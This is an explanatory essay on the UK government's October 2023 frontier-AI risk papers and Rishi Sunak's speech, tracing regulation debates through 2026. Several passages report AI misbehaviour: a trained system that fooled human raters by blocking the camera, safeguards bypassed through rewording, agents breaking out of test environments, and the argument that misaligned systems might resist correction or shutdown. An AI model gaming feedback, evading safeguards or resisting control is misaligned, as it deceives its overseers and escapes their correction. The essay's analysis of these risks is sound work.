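# The UK government's October 2023 papers on frontier AI risk and Rishi Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023

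## Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023 and the publications around it

In the last week of October 2023, the British government published several papers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech about them. The occasion was the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. No government had convened such a summit before. About 150 political leaders, AI executives, academics and people from civil society groups attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

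The summit dealt with frontier AI, which the government defined as any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. Under this definition, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 stopped counting once better ones came out. In a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the government named two main concerns for the summit. One was misuse, for instance by people planning cyberattacks or designing biological weapons. The other was loss of control, where AI systems act on their own against human intentions or values. Bias, crime and election disruption had a smaller place on the agenda.

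The main publications and events were these:

- 25 October 2023: the discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, with two annexes. Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI*, is the work of the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science and long-term trends (the GO-Science report). Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, draws partly on intelligence assessments (the security assessment).
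- 26 October: Sunak's speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.
- 27 October: a government guide to safety practices for AI developers, and the safety policies of seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI).
- 1 and 2 November: the summit.

The publication date of the UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI* (2023), is uncertain by a day. Its web page and its entry in the summit summary are both dated 25 October. But officials wrote in the press release that the paper had come out "today (Thursday 26 October)", although the footer is dated the 25th. They may have put everything online on Wednesday evening for Thursday's news.

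On the same web page, the government said that the discussion paper did not represent its policy. Sunak set out the policy in his speech.

### What Sunak said about the dangers

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak first described the speech he would rather have given, about the benefits of AI. He had spent that morning at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where researchers were building a model to predict heart attacks, strokes and Parkinson's disease from a single picture of a patient's eyes. He then warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. Terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction on a larger scale, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of system people sometimes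 call superintelligence.

To support that last point, he quoted a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published in May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability and proposed no policy, which is partly why so many people could sign.

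Sunak immediately hedged, saying that the risk was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now" and that he did not want to be alarmist. He noted that some experts think it will never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did, and that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warn of a risk in their own technology. His argument, like the case for buying insurance, rests mainly on the size of the possible loss. He gave no figure for its likelihood, so listeners could not tell how much precaution he thought was justified.

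Sunak treated the fact that the warnings came from AI developers as a reason to believe them. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, was more critical of the developers' role. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), a collection of reactions from the day of the speech, she wrote that serious researchers, many of them women, had raised the alarm for years, but that Sunak took an interest only when powerful men with ties to big technology companies joined in. In her view, those men had helped to create the risks. They could give governments information, but should not dominate the discussion because their conflicts of interest were too serious.

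Sunak then set out a plan with three parts. First, the government would test AI models itself, through a new AI Safety Institute. Second, Sunak would use the summit to seek a first shared international statement on the nature of the risks, and would propose a global expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The third part was economic, and in it he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers and £100 million to speed up the use of AI in treating previously incurable diseases. For safety, he cited £100 million already invested in a taskforce, which he said was more than any other country had spent. The computing money was more than thirty times as much, but the comparison is rough because computers are expensive and quantum computing is largely a separate field.

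### The case against rushing to regulate

Sunak gave a fairly strong argument for regulation before saying, surprisingly, that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that even they did not always understand what their models could become capable of. They also had an incentive to build the best models quickest. He argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that only states had the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. He concluded that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework".

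That sentence rests on two separate premises. The first is a presumption in favour of innovation, which Sunak called a point of principle and a hallmark of the British economy. The second is that AI is still poorly understood, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". This second premise would matter even to a government with no special fondness for innovation, but it weakens as understanding grows, while the first does not.

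Afterwards Sunak told journalists, in remarks that appear in City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, that Britain tends to regulate by broad principles and in proportion to the risk, and that this had served its technology, life sciences and finance industries well. He said the government should build its understanding first and leave practical measures for later, "when we know exactly what we're dealing with".

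Sunak was therefore postponing legislation until a condition was met, and that condition is hard to meet. The government defines frontier AI as the newest and most capable kind, so there will always be some that officials have only just begun to examine. Sunak also said that the right action would become clearer once people understood the risks, "if they manifest themselves". This is reasonable enough for fraud or disinformation, because a government can legislate after the harm appears. It does not work for the loss of control he had described a few minutes earlier, because nobody might be able to undo the first clear case.

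Ignorance about AI is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules. If Parliament in 2023 had fixed a list of tests that every model must pass, or a particular measure of dangerous capability, it would have written a guess into law, because researchers disagreed about which tests meant anything. Other kinds of law need far less technical knowledge. Parliament could have required developers to let government testers examine a model before release, or to report serious accidents, and the government would have learned from both. If the trouble is that ministers know too little, and that those who know most are in a commercial hurry, Sunak's premise comes closer to supporting compulsory access than to opposing it.

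Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, disputed the premise that nobody understands AI. In the University of Oxford collection, he called this view "overly bleak", given how much research there is on how these systems work and on their social and ethical risks. He also pointed to laws based on values rather than on a particular technology. Anti-discrimination law applies to new machines as it did to old ones, and the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive had rules for automated processing long before modern AI. He argued that a government that waits for the effects to become clear lets companies decide what is possible and appropriate to regulate, and can then only react.

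His examples work well for discrimination and privacy, where society settled the values long ago. They help less with a model that might assist in making a weapon, because everyone already agrees that models shouldn't do this and the difficulty is finding out whether the model is capable of it.

Sunak implicitly replied to all this in the speech. The companies had already given Britain privileged access to their models, which he said no other country had. A government team with that access could start work immediately, while a statute takes years. His AI minister, Viscount Camrose, gave the example of the Online Safety Bill, which became law that same week after starting under David Cameron, who left office in 2016. In PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*, Camrose concluded that the government must draw up AI safety rules more quickly than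 that, or the technology would have "moved on". The slow pace of lawmaking is therefore a reason to begin drafting early as well as to test first.

The weak point in the reply is that the testing Sunak proposed was voluntary. A company could withdraw the access it gave government testers, and the testers could not block the release of a model they found dangerous.

### Other objections

Several critics thought Sunak was focusing on the wrong dangers. Computer Weekly quoted a panel that met at the Royal Society on 25 October, the day before the speech, so its members were responding to the government's general emphasis. Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI company Stability AI, said that talk of frontier risks narrows attention to "a small basket of speculative risks" and away from everyday ones. Gina Neff, of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, worried that a few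 firms with advanced AI would dictate the terms of the economy, an issue she said was not on the summit's agenda. Andrew Pakes, deputy general secretary of the trade union Prospect, responded to the speech itself, objecting that the summit excluded workers and unions while employers were already bringing AI into workplaces.

Mittelstadt shared some of this worry but was relieved that the government's papers covered near-term social harms more fully than he had expected. He was bothered that they left out AI's harm to the environment.

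Two Oxford professors doubted the long-range fears about AI. Lionel Tarassenko, an electrical engineer, argued that extrapolation without data is often no better than chance, and that researchers would learn more from existing failures, such as those of driverless taxis in San Francisco. Like Sunak, he stressed evidence, but he added that regulation might be needed if the taxi companies refused to share their data. Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, wrote that AI was several key stages of development away from going out of control, and that the present danger lay in systems that decide who gets a loan or a school place.

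Some of those judgements have held up better than others. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* that AI agents, which are systems that take many steps towards a goal with little human involvement, had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Tarassenko's supporting data for the longer-term risks has therefore started to arrive, and Holweg's several stages now look like fewer. But Holweg also said that British rules were irrelevant to most AI companies, which would comply with whatever standard the United States, the EU and the big firms settled on, and British ministers now say something similar.

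Matthew Gill and Paul Shepley of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, came nearest to defending the policy. In *Government*, Gill and Shepley (2023) distinguished between developing AI and applying it. They thought stricter British rules on development would achieve little beyond what international standards did and might drive developers abroad, but that rules on how people use AI were worth having. They allowed a possible exception if existential threats from artificial general intelligence came closer. They also warned that, with light regulation, Britain could lose influence if America and the EU agreed on prescriptive rules without it. If domestic controls only gain time, they wrote, they are worthwhile only if the government uses that time either to build an international consensus or to prepare its own people for lost jobs, misinformation and attacks on infrastructure.

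### What became of the three proposals

The government launched the institute at the summit, where the companies present agreed to let it test their models before release. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It remains a testing and research body without regulatory powers.

The international statement on risks became the Bletchley Declaration, which the countries attending agreed on 1 November 2023.

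Sunak had wanted a standing global expert panel, but the countries backed something somewhat more limited, a "State of the Science" report. Britain commissioned it from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and academics wrote it with advice from national representatives. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*.

Participants at the Bletchley summit discussed regulation again within a week of the speech. According to the UK government's summary, several suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course, and some raised the idea that governments should presume certain models dangerous until developers prove them safe.

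### British law on frontier AI by December 2026

Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow science and technology secretary, complained on the day of the speech that the government still had no concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models. Labour won the July 2024 election, and Kyle became technology secretary. That November he promised a bill for 2025 that would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and widen the institute's remit, as Makaryan (2024) noted in *Policy Highlights, Week of November 4, 2025* (the year in the title is an error).

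No such law followed. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including no statutory power to obtain access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. Sunak's 2023 approach relied on voluntary cooperation, which the committee said had made the institute's work possible but does not guarantee access before release or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

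Ministers have sent mixed signals about closing the gaps. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in the summer of 2026, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised regulation for the "material risks" to jobs and national security, according to Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026). By early October the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary". The government said it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a measure to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to cover loss of control as well. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is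 quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government then tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans had to remain in control of the technology. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee that had reported twelve days earlier, was among the MPs who questioned him. In Byrne's published transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham read from a letter the institute had sent him the day before. The institute's scientists believed, though with great uncertainty, that on the present course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness by developers about risks and incidents, independent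 verification, and AI for good. He wants a G20 agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a domestic law on frontier models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) summarised interviews in which he said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He said that no single country could pass such a law, and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. This is hard to reconcile with the October clause, unless ministers want a reserve power without a routine duty to test.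 Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds argued against legislating because the leading developers are American and Chinese and can keep their models away from a country whose laws they dislike. He did not cite a lack of understanding of AI. Sunak had offered voluntary access to models in place of a law, and the risk of losing that access has become a reason not to pass one.

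### Sunak's later views and paid roles

Sunak left office in July 2024. In October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted the jobs of former ministers, published its advice on his paid, part-time posts as a senior adviser at Anthropic and Microsoft. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic, the committee found no sign that the post was a reward for decisions in office, but saw a reasonable concern that the company might appear to gain unfair access and influence at a time of intense lobbying over AI regulation. It therefore barred Sunak from lobbying the government for Anthropic, or starting any contact with the government on its behalf, until July 2026, two years after his last day as a minister. The *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft has much the same conditions. Sunak told the committee that he would give the pay from both posts to the Richmond Project,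 a charity he set up with his wife.

The next month he told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that "The right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies such as OpenAI were working well with the testers in London. In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, Olson (2025) thought his view had softened considerably since 2023. When she said companies might one day withdraw from voluntary testing, he replied, "So far we haven't reached that point, which is positive", according to the reprint of her column in Mint.

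Olson called this a U-turn. That seems a little strong, since Sunak never promised a statute in the Royal Society speech. He did tell reporters that day that something more practical would follow once the understanding was there. By 2025, after two years of work by the institute he founded, that second step had disappeared.

Sunak still argues for outside testing of AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could outperform humans at some hacking tasks. Sunak told the BBC that the concern over Mythos showed "we shouldn't rely on companies to mark their own homework", and praised Anthropic for letting the British institute test the model first, as Islam reported in *AI is flattening the jobs market for young people, says Sunak*. He has grown more worried about jobs. He told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that AI might spread too fast and too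 widely for new work to replace the old in time, and that he wished he had spoken to the country more about the coming change while prime minister.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies Sunak advises, has now gone further than Sunak on binding law. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation for frontier developers that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

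## The discussion paper and the security assessment

Officials set out most of the reasoning behind Sunak's speech in the discussion paper. The government thanked eight outside experts for commenting on it. They included Yoshua Bengio; Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who studies how to keep AI systems under human control; Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere; and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. The paper does not represent government policy or the reviewers' views. The reviewers' disagreements may explain why most of the alarming passages come with an opposing view, and why the officials seldom say which side has the better evidence.

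The officials' main conclusion was that AI risks need more research. They also named an "overarching risk" that people would lose trust in AI and so permanently miss its benefits. Ranking this risk first is odd, because the paper later discusses a permanent loss of human control.

### Why officials expected AI to keep improving

Frontier AI in 2023 consisted mainly of large language models. Developers first train these models on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, then train them further on smaller, carefully chosen datasets so that they behave as intended. The first stage takes the vast majority of the computing power.

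The government attributed recent progress to three inputs:

- Computing power: the amount that developers used for training had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, or nearly sixfold a year, mostly because they spent more money.
- Algorithms: improvements had roughly halved the computing power needed for a given result each year. Ten years at that rate would make the same hardware go about a thousand times further.
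- Data: the amount of training data had grown by more than 50% a year.

Since these inputs improve separately, officials thought a problem with one of them was unlikely to stop progress altogether. They expected rapid progress for several more years, but thought sustaining it past 2030 would probably require new methods. In a footnote, they took the reported $50 million cost of the computing power behind GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and calculated that tripling spending every year for seven years would bring it to $150 billion. (The correct figure is about $110 billion, which supports much the same conclusion.) Developers would also run short of good text on the internet.

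Researchers can use the amount of computing power and data that go into a model to predict fairly accurately how well it will guess the next word. These relationships, called scaling laws, had held over many orders of magnitude. Average scores across many tests also rise fairly predictably, but particular abilities do not. Some have appeared suddenly as models grew, although researchers dispute how to interpret those cases. A developer may therefore know roughly how much better its next model will be without knowing whether the model could help someone break into a computer network.

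This is a good reason to test models, but officials also gave a reason to distrust the tests. Users often discover abilities that developers missed before release, and they can cheaply add others with better prompts, tools or extra training. A model that passes a safety test may therefore be able to do more a few months later.

Officials also said that AI could speed up AI research and leave less time to prepare. This speed-up seems to have begun. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR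 found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

### Human-level AI and the progress of agents

The officials were cautious about predicting human-level AI. In some surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of it by 2035 above 10%, as did some forecasts based on computing costs and research effort. The officials noted that only about a fifth of the researchers invited to these surveys had replied, and that many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match people within twenty years. That view is compatible with the survey results, because someone who gives an event a 10% chance doesn't expect it to happen.

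In 2023 the doubters could point to AI agents, which struggled with most tasks. Agents got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step. The officials cited an August 2023 test of four agents, which were unreliable at listing the top ten BBC news stories and could not find out whom a company had recently hired.

Megan Kinniment, the lead author on that test, is also named first on METR's latest measurements. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes. By March 2025 the best models had reached about 50 minutes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 14 and a half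 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks to its tests. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The time horizons come mostly from software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a model that succeeds half the time is not very reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do substantially worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm. Models also still have weak judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the 2023 remark that agents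 fail at most tasks is badly out of date for programming.

### Why developers may spend too little on safety

Before turning to particular harms, the officials described conditions that could make all of them worse. Some are technical. Developers set up a learning process rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, and this process produces hundreds of billions of numbers that even they cannot interpret. They also have to teach goals indirectly, and the model can learn the wrong thing. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human feedback to train an AI system to grasp a ball, but it learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, which made the people scoring it think it had succeeded. Safeguards are also fragile, and in 2023 people could often get round them with simple changes of wording.

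Other conditions concern how companies release models. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can watch how people use it and withdraw access. A company that publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model) can do neither, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safety training fairly cheaply. The officials added that such openness is essential for innovation and wider safety research.

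The officials' economic argument matters most because it explains why developers might neglect safety even where they know how to improve it. A developer earns the revenue from its model, but if criminals use the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Economists call this an externality, and the officials compared it to carbon emissions. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will spend less on safety than would be best for society.

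Competition also discourages companies from delaying models for testing. A company that holds one back for six months may lose customers to rivals that don't, while everyone shares the benefit of the delay. All the companies might prefer a slower pace, yet each would suffer by slowing down alone. As evidence of the rivalry, the officials cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". They thought countries faced a similar collective action problem.

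This argument is stronger because it does not require anyone to be reckless. It works less well for faults that customers notice, since a company whose model invents facts will lose business and so has a strong reason to fix it. It works best for rare disasters. These could cost far more than any company could pay, and a developer might run the risk for years without paying anything. The officials did not estimate how much developers underspend, and said only that incentives "may" be insufficient. In May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, made a similar point in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, warning that developers rushing to release a market-leading model might prioritise an early release over security.

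Economists usually propose taxes, legal liability or rules that bind every competitor to correct an externality. The officials discussed none of these for AI. They called instead for more research, a shared understanding of the risks and international cooperation, but research alone doesn't change the incentives. They also worried that a few companies might come to dominate the market. This partly conflicts with their worry about competition, because a handful of developers could agree on safety rules more easily than fifty could.

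### Societal harms and misuse

"Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI" listed false information, disruption to jobs, and bias as societal harms. Models can produce convincing falsehoods cheaply, and people can dismiss real recordings as fakes. Tesla's lawyers had already told a court that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. According to the paper, deleting race and gender from the training data generally does not prevent bias, because a model can infer them from names and locations.

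The passage on jobs relies heavily on history. About 60% of today's job categories did not exist in 1940, and before 1980 new jobs roughly made up for those lost to automation. History is a weaker guide if AI can also do the new jobs, and the officials had described companies trying to build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Misuse covers cyberattacks, deliberate disinformation, and biological or chemical weapons. Experts disagreed about the biological risk. The officials noted that several studies had shown that models could give laboratory advice, but that none had controlled for what people could find with existing tools such as a web search.

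Hong and colleagues (2026) have since run the kind of trial that was missing, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with or without help from AI models, and registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. AI help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a model's score on a written test, and it counts against the more alarming claims about mid-2025 models. But a trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect, the result may not hold for later models, and someone with laboratory training might gain more than a novice. The developers' own tests were less reassuring, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models might help someone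 make a biological weapon, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

### Two ways to lose control

People might lose control of AI by handing decisions over to it. For example, a bank might let an AI system make its lending decisions because the system is cheaper than staff, and its competitors might do the same. After some years the experienced staff would have left and other systems would depend on the AI's output, so taking the decisions back would be expensive and risky. This could happen without any developer intending it. The officials thought that people might find it hard to stop even if they saw it happening, as with climate change.

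They argued that this had already started, since organisations were using "misaligned" systems, which pursue goals nobody intended. Their examples included recommendation algorithms that promote extremist content and medical software that misdiagnoses patients. "Misaligned" is a loose description of the medical software, which may just be inaccurate. The example shows that people trust flawed software, but that is only the first step in the story about the bank.

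The other route is that AI systems themselves act to gain influence. The officials said that such a system would need a disposition to reduce human control, and the capability to succeed when people try to stop it. A terrorist could supply the disposition, for instance by giving the system a goal of preserving itself. It could also arise by accident, and here the argument has several steps:

1. Developers do not know how to make sure that a system has exactly the goal they intended, and researchers have seen many unintended goals in the laboratory.
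2. Many different goals are easier to achieve with less human control.
3. An advanced system may consistently do whatever advances its goal.
4. Such a system might therefore resist control, although nobody told it to.

The third step seems the most doubtful. A program that pursues the wrong goal in a simple game may not pursue any single goal in the varied situations of real life. The officials recorded that some researchers doubt anyone can assess such scenarios at all, while others consider them the default result of how companies now develop AI.

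The discussion paper examined the ability of AI systems to manipulate people, hack, and survive and spread across computer networks, and found early signs of all three. In an online study of 1,500 people, those who did a writing task with an AI model that favoured one opinion on the topic moved towards that opinion. No system in 2023 could survive and spread by itself, but AI agents could already do some of the tasks involved. A catastrophe would also require AI systems to gain or be given control over something important, such as military or financial systems. The paper called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

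Disposition and capability are best considered separately, because we may learn little about one from evidence of the other. Longer time horizons are evidence of capability, as are the cases reported to Parliament in November 2026, in which agents broke out of test environments. Those cases are weaker evidence of disposition, since an agent might break out merely to finish its task.

### The security assessment's forecasts

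Sunak told his audience that the government was publishing an assessment by the UK intelligence communities. He was referring to *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which lists a broader range of sources, including existing and new research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and publicly available information. It does not identify which judgements rest on secret intelligence, so Sunak's label gave the document slightly more authority than it claims.

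The assessment is short, leaves out military uses and barely touches on loss of control. But its authors made forecasts that people can now check, using a probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts share. Each phrase stands for a range of probabilities:

| Phrase | Probability | Example from the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI will make attacks easier for less skilled people |
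| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will adopt AI as fast as everyone else |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical risks will rise as AI enters infrastructure |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | AI will speed up fields such as quantum computing |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models will overtake the best commercial ones by 2025 |
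| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |

Some of the document's forecasts are harder to check. It says criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware with AI, but not less likely than what. "By 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year, and one passage refers to the next 18 months, which ended in April 2025.

The forecast about open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, proved correct. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues found that these models were still less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that the gap had narrowed. The lag is only mildly comforting, because an attacker can use any model that is good enough for the attack.

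Officials also thought it unlikely that progress would slow before 2025, and METR's measurements support them.

The forecast about less skilled attackers has largely proved correct. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC expected novices to gain most, from a low base, in phishing and stealing passwords, and to gain nothing in moving through a network once inside. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that by November 2026 the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models with software built by security professionals to test defences. These tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But the NCSC said none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

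According to the NCSC, AI has changed the speed, scale and cost of attacks more than the kind of attack. This fits the 2023 judgement that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than create new ones. There is less support for the officials' stronger claim that AI would let unskilled people carry out "previously unattainable" attacks.

Hacking had not been fully automated by May 2025, when the NCSC reassessed the threat. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027 and said that skilled people would have to stay involved. That forecast now looks less reliable. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built. Solving a test is different from attacking a defended organisation, but the models solved this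 one before 2027 had begun.

If attackers do automate advanced hacking next year, that will not refute the NCSC's forecast. "Unlikely" means a probability of about 30%, so one such event happening is only weak evidence against the forecaster. A critic would need many of the analysts' forecasts to judge them fairly. If they had made ten independent forecasts at 30% and none of the events had happened, that would be suspicious, because the chance of it is only about 3%. If something they called almost certain failed to happen, that would count against them more than a single "unlikely" event happening, because it should occur at most one time in twenty.

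The same reasoning limits the credit the analysts can claim for 2023. If their forecasts about hacking, open-source models, less skilled attackers and the pace of progress were independent, and they had every probability right, all four expected outcomes would occur only about 40% of the time. The forecasts are not independent, however, because all four depend on how fast AI improves.

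## The Government Office for Science report on future risks

*Future risks of frontier AI*, by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), looked ahead to 2030, five years further than the security assessment. GO-Science officials did desk research and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, often with what they admitted were "unreasonable deadlines". Seven of the people they thanked worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and others came from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the officials also consulted Lionel Tarassenko and Ben Brooks, who both criticised the emphasis on speculative risks in the week the report came out. Like the discussion paper, the report is not a statement of government policy.

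### When human-level AI might arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as people across most cognitive tasks. The experts' estimates for its arrival ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. Several people at the leading developers thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years, while other experts thought it was impossible. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, estimates of the date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2040 to 2068. The officials did not claim that their experts were a representative sample, and the experts did not all mean the same thing by AGI.

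The experts also disagreed about how AGI might come about. Some thought the existing type of model would need only more computing power and data. Others expected scaling to run into limits, so that researchers would also need new designs and algorithms. Both groups have turned out to be partly right. The underlying type of model is still the same. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says that scale drove progress until mid-2024, but that the largest recent gains came from further training after the first stage, including training models to reason before they answer.

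The officials warned that many of those who predicted AGI soon had a commercial interest in it. A company that seems close to building a very powerful model attracts investors, and users whose data help improve the next one. The officials thought these incentives were highly likely to influence what people in the industry said, in public and in private. Sunak, by contrast, cited the developers' warnings as a reason to take the danger seriously.

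The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Claiming that AGI is close helps a company raise money, but it is less clear that warning that AGI might kill everyone does. The commercial motive is therefore a better reason to discount the developers' predictions of when AGI will arrive than their warnings about its dangers. Discounting what developers say is also difficult because they know the most. The officials acknowledged that insiders may have a clearer idea of what the next models will do, and that independent experts generally could not examine how the models worked.

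The officials decided that a focus on AGI "may not be productive" and framed their report around capabilities. A model that was far better than any person at breaking into computers but very bad at running a business would be dangerous, though few people would call it AGI. The decision still looks sound, and in 2026 GO-Science again advised policymakers not to fixate on the AGI threshold.

### The passage on existential risk

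The officials defined existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse, which is fairly broad, since a society might recover from a collapse. They concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that highly capable future models could pose an existential threat if misaligned or inadequately controlled. (In the summary they also listed misuse.) They immediately added that many experts consider the likelihood very low and see few plausible routes to such an outcome. Others worried that nobody can independently test claims about hypothetical systems, and that the subject draws attention away from more certain harms.

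The phrase "cannot rule out" describes the evidence and implies no particular probability. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can agree with it, as can someone who puts it at one in two. Ruling out the threat would require good evidence that no future system could ever do such a thing, and it is hard to see how anyone could have that for machines that do not exist yet. We would lack that evidence whether or not the danger was real, so we can infer almost nothing from its absence about how large the danger is.

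The statement still has some use, because it contradicts the claims that the risk is pure science fiction and that governments can safely ignore it. It may also be enough to justify cheap precautions, such as research. But a government can't use it to decide whether to spend £100 million or £10 billion, or whether to halt the training of new models, because those decisions depend on how likely the threat is.

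In the summary, the officials came closest to giving a number when they wrote that many experts see an existential threat as "highly unlikely". This is confusing because the intelligence analysts' yardstick, which they reprinted at the end of *Future risks of frontier AI*, defines "highly unlikely" as 10–20%. People who believed there was even a 10% chance of extinction or collapse would hardly count as sceptics. The officials probably meant the phrase in its everyday sense, since they wrote "very low likelihood" in the main text. But they used other phrases from the yardstick elsewhere in the report, and did not say that they meant this one differently.

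As in the discussion paper, a model would first need some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance. To pose an existential risk, the GO-Science officials argued, it would also have to be able to manipulate those systems while defeating attempts to stop it. The damage could be indirect, for instance if the model's actions started a war. The officials described three pathways:

- **Misalignment.** A highly autonomous, self-improving system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and they are unable to correct it or switch it off.
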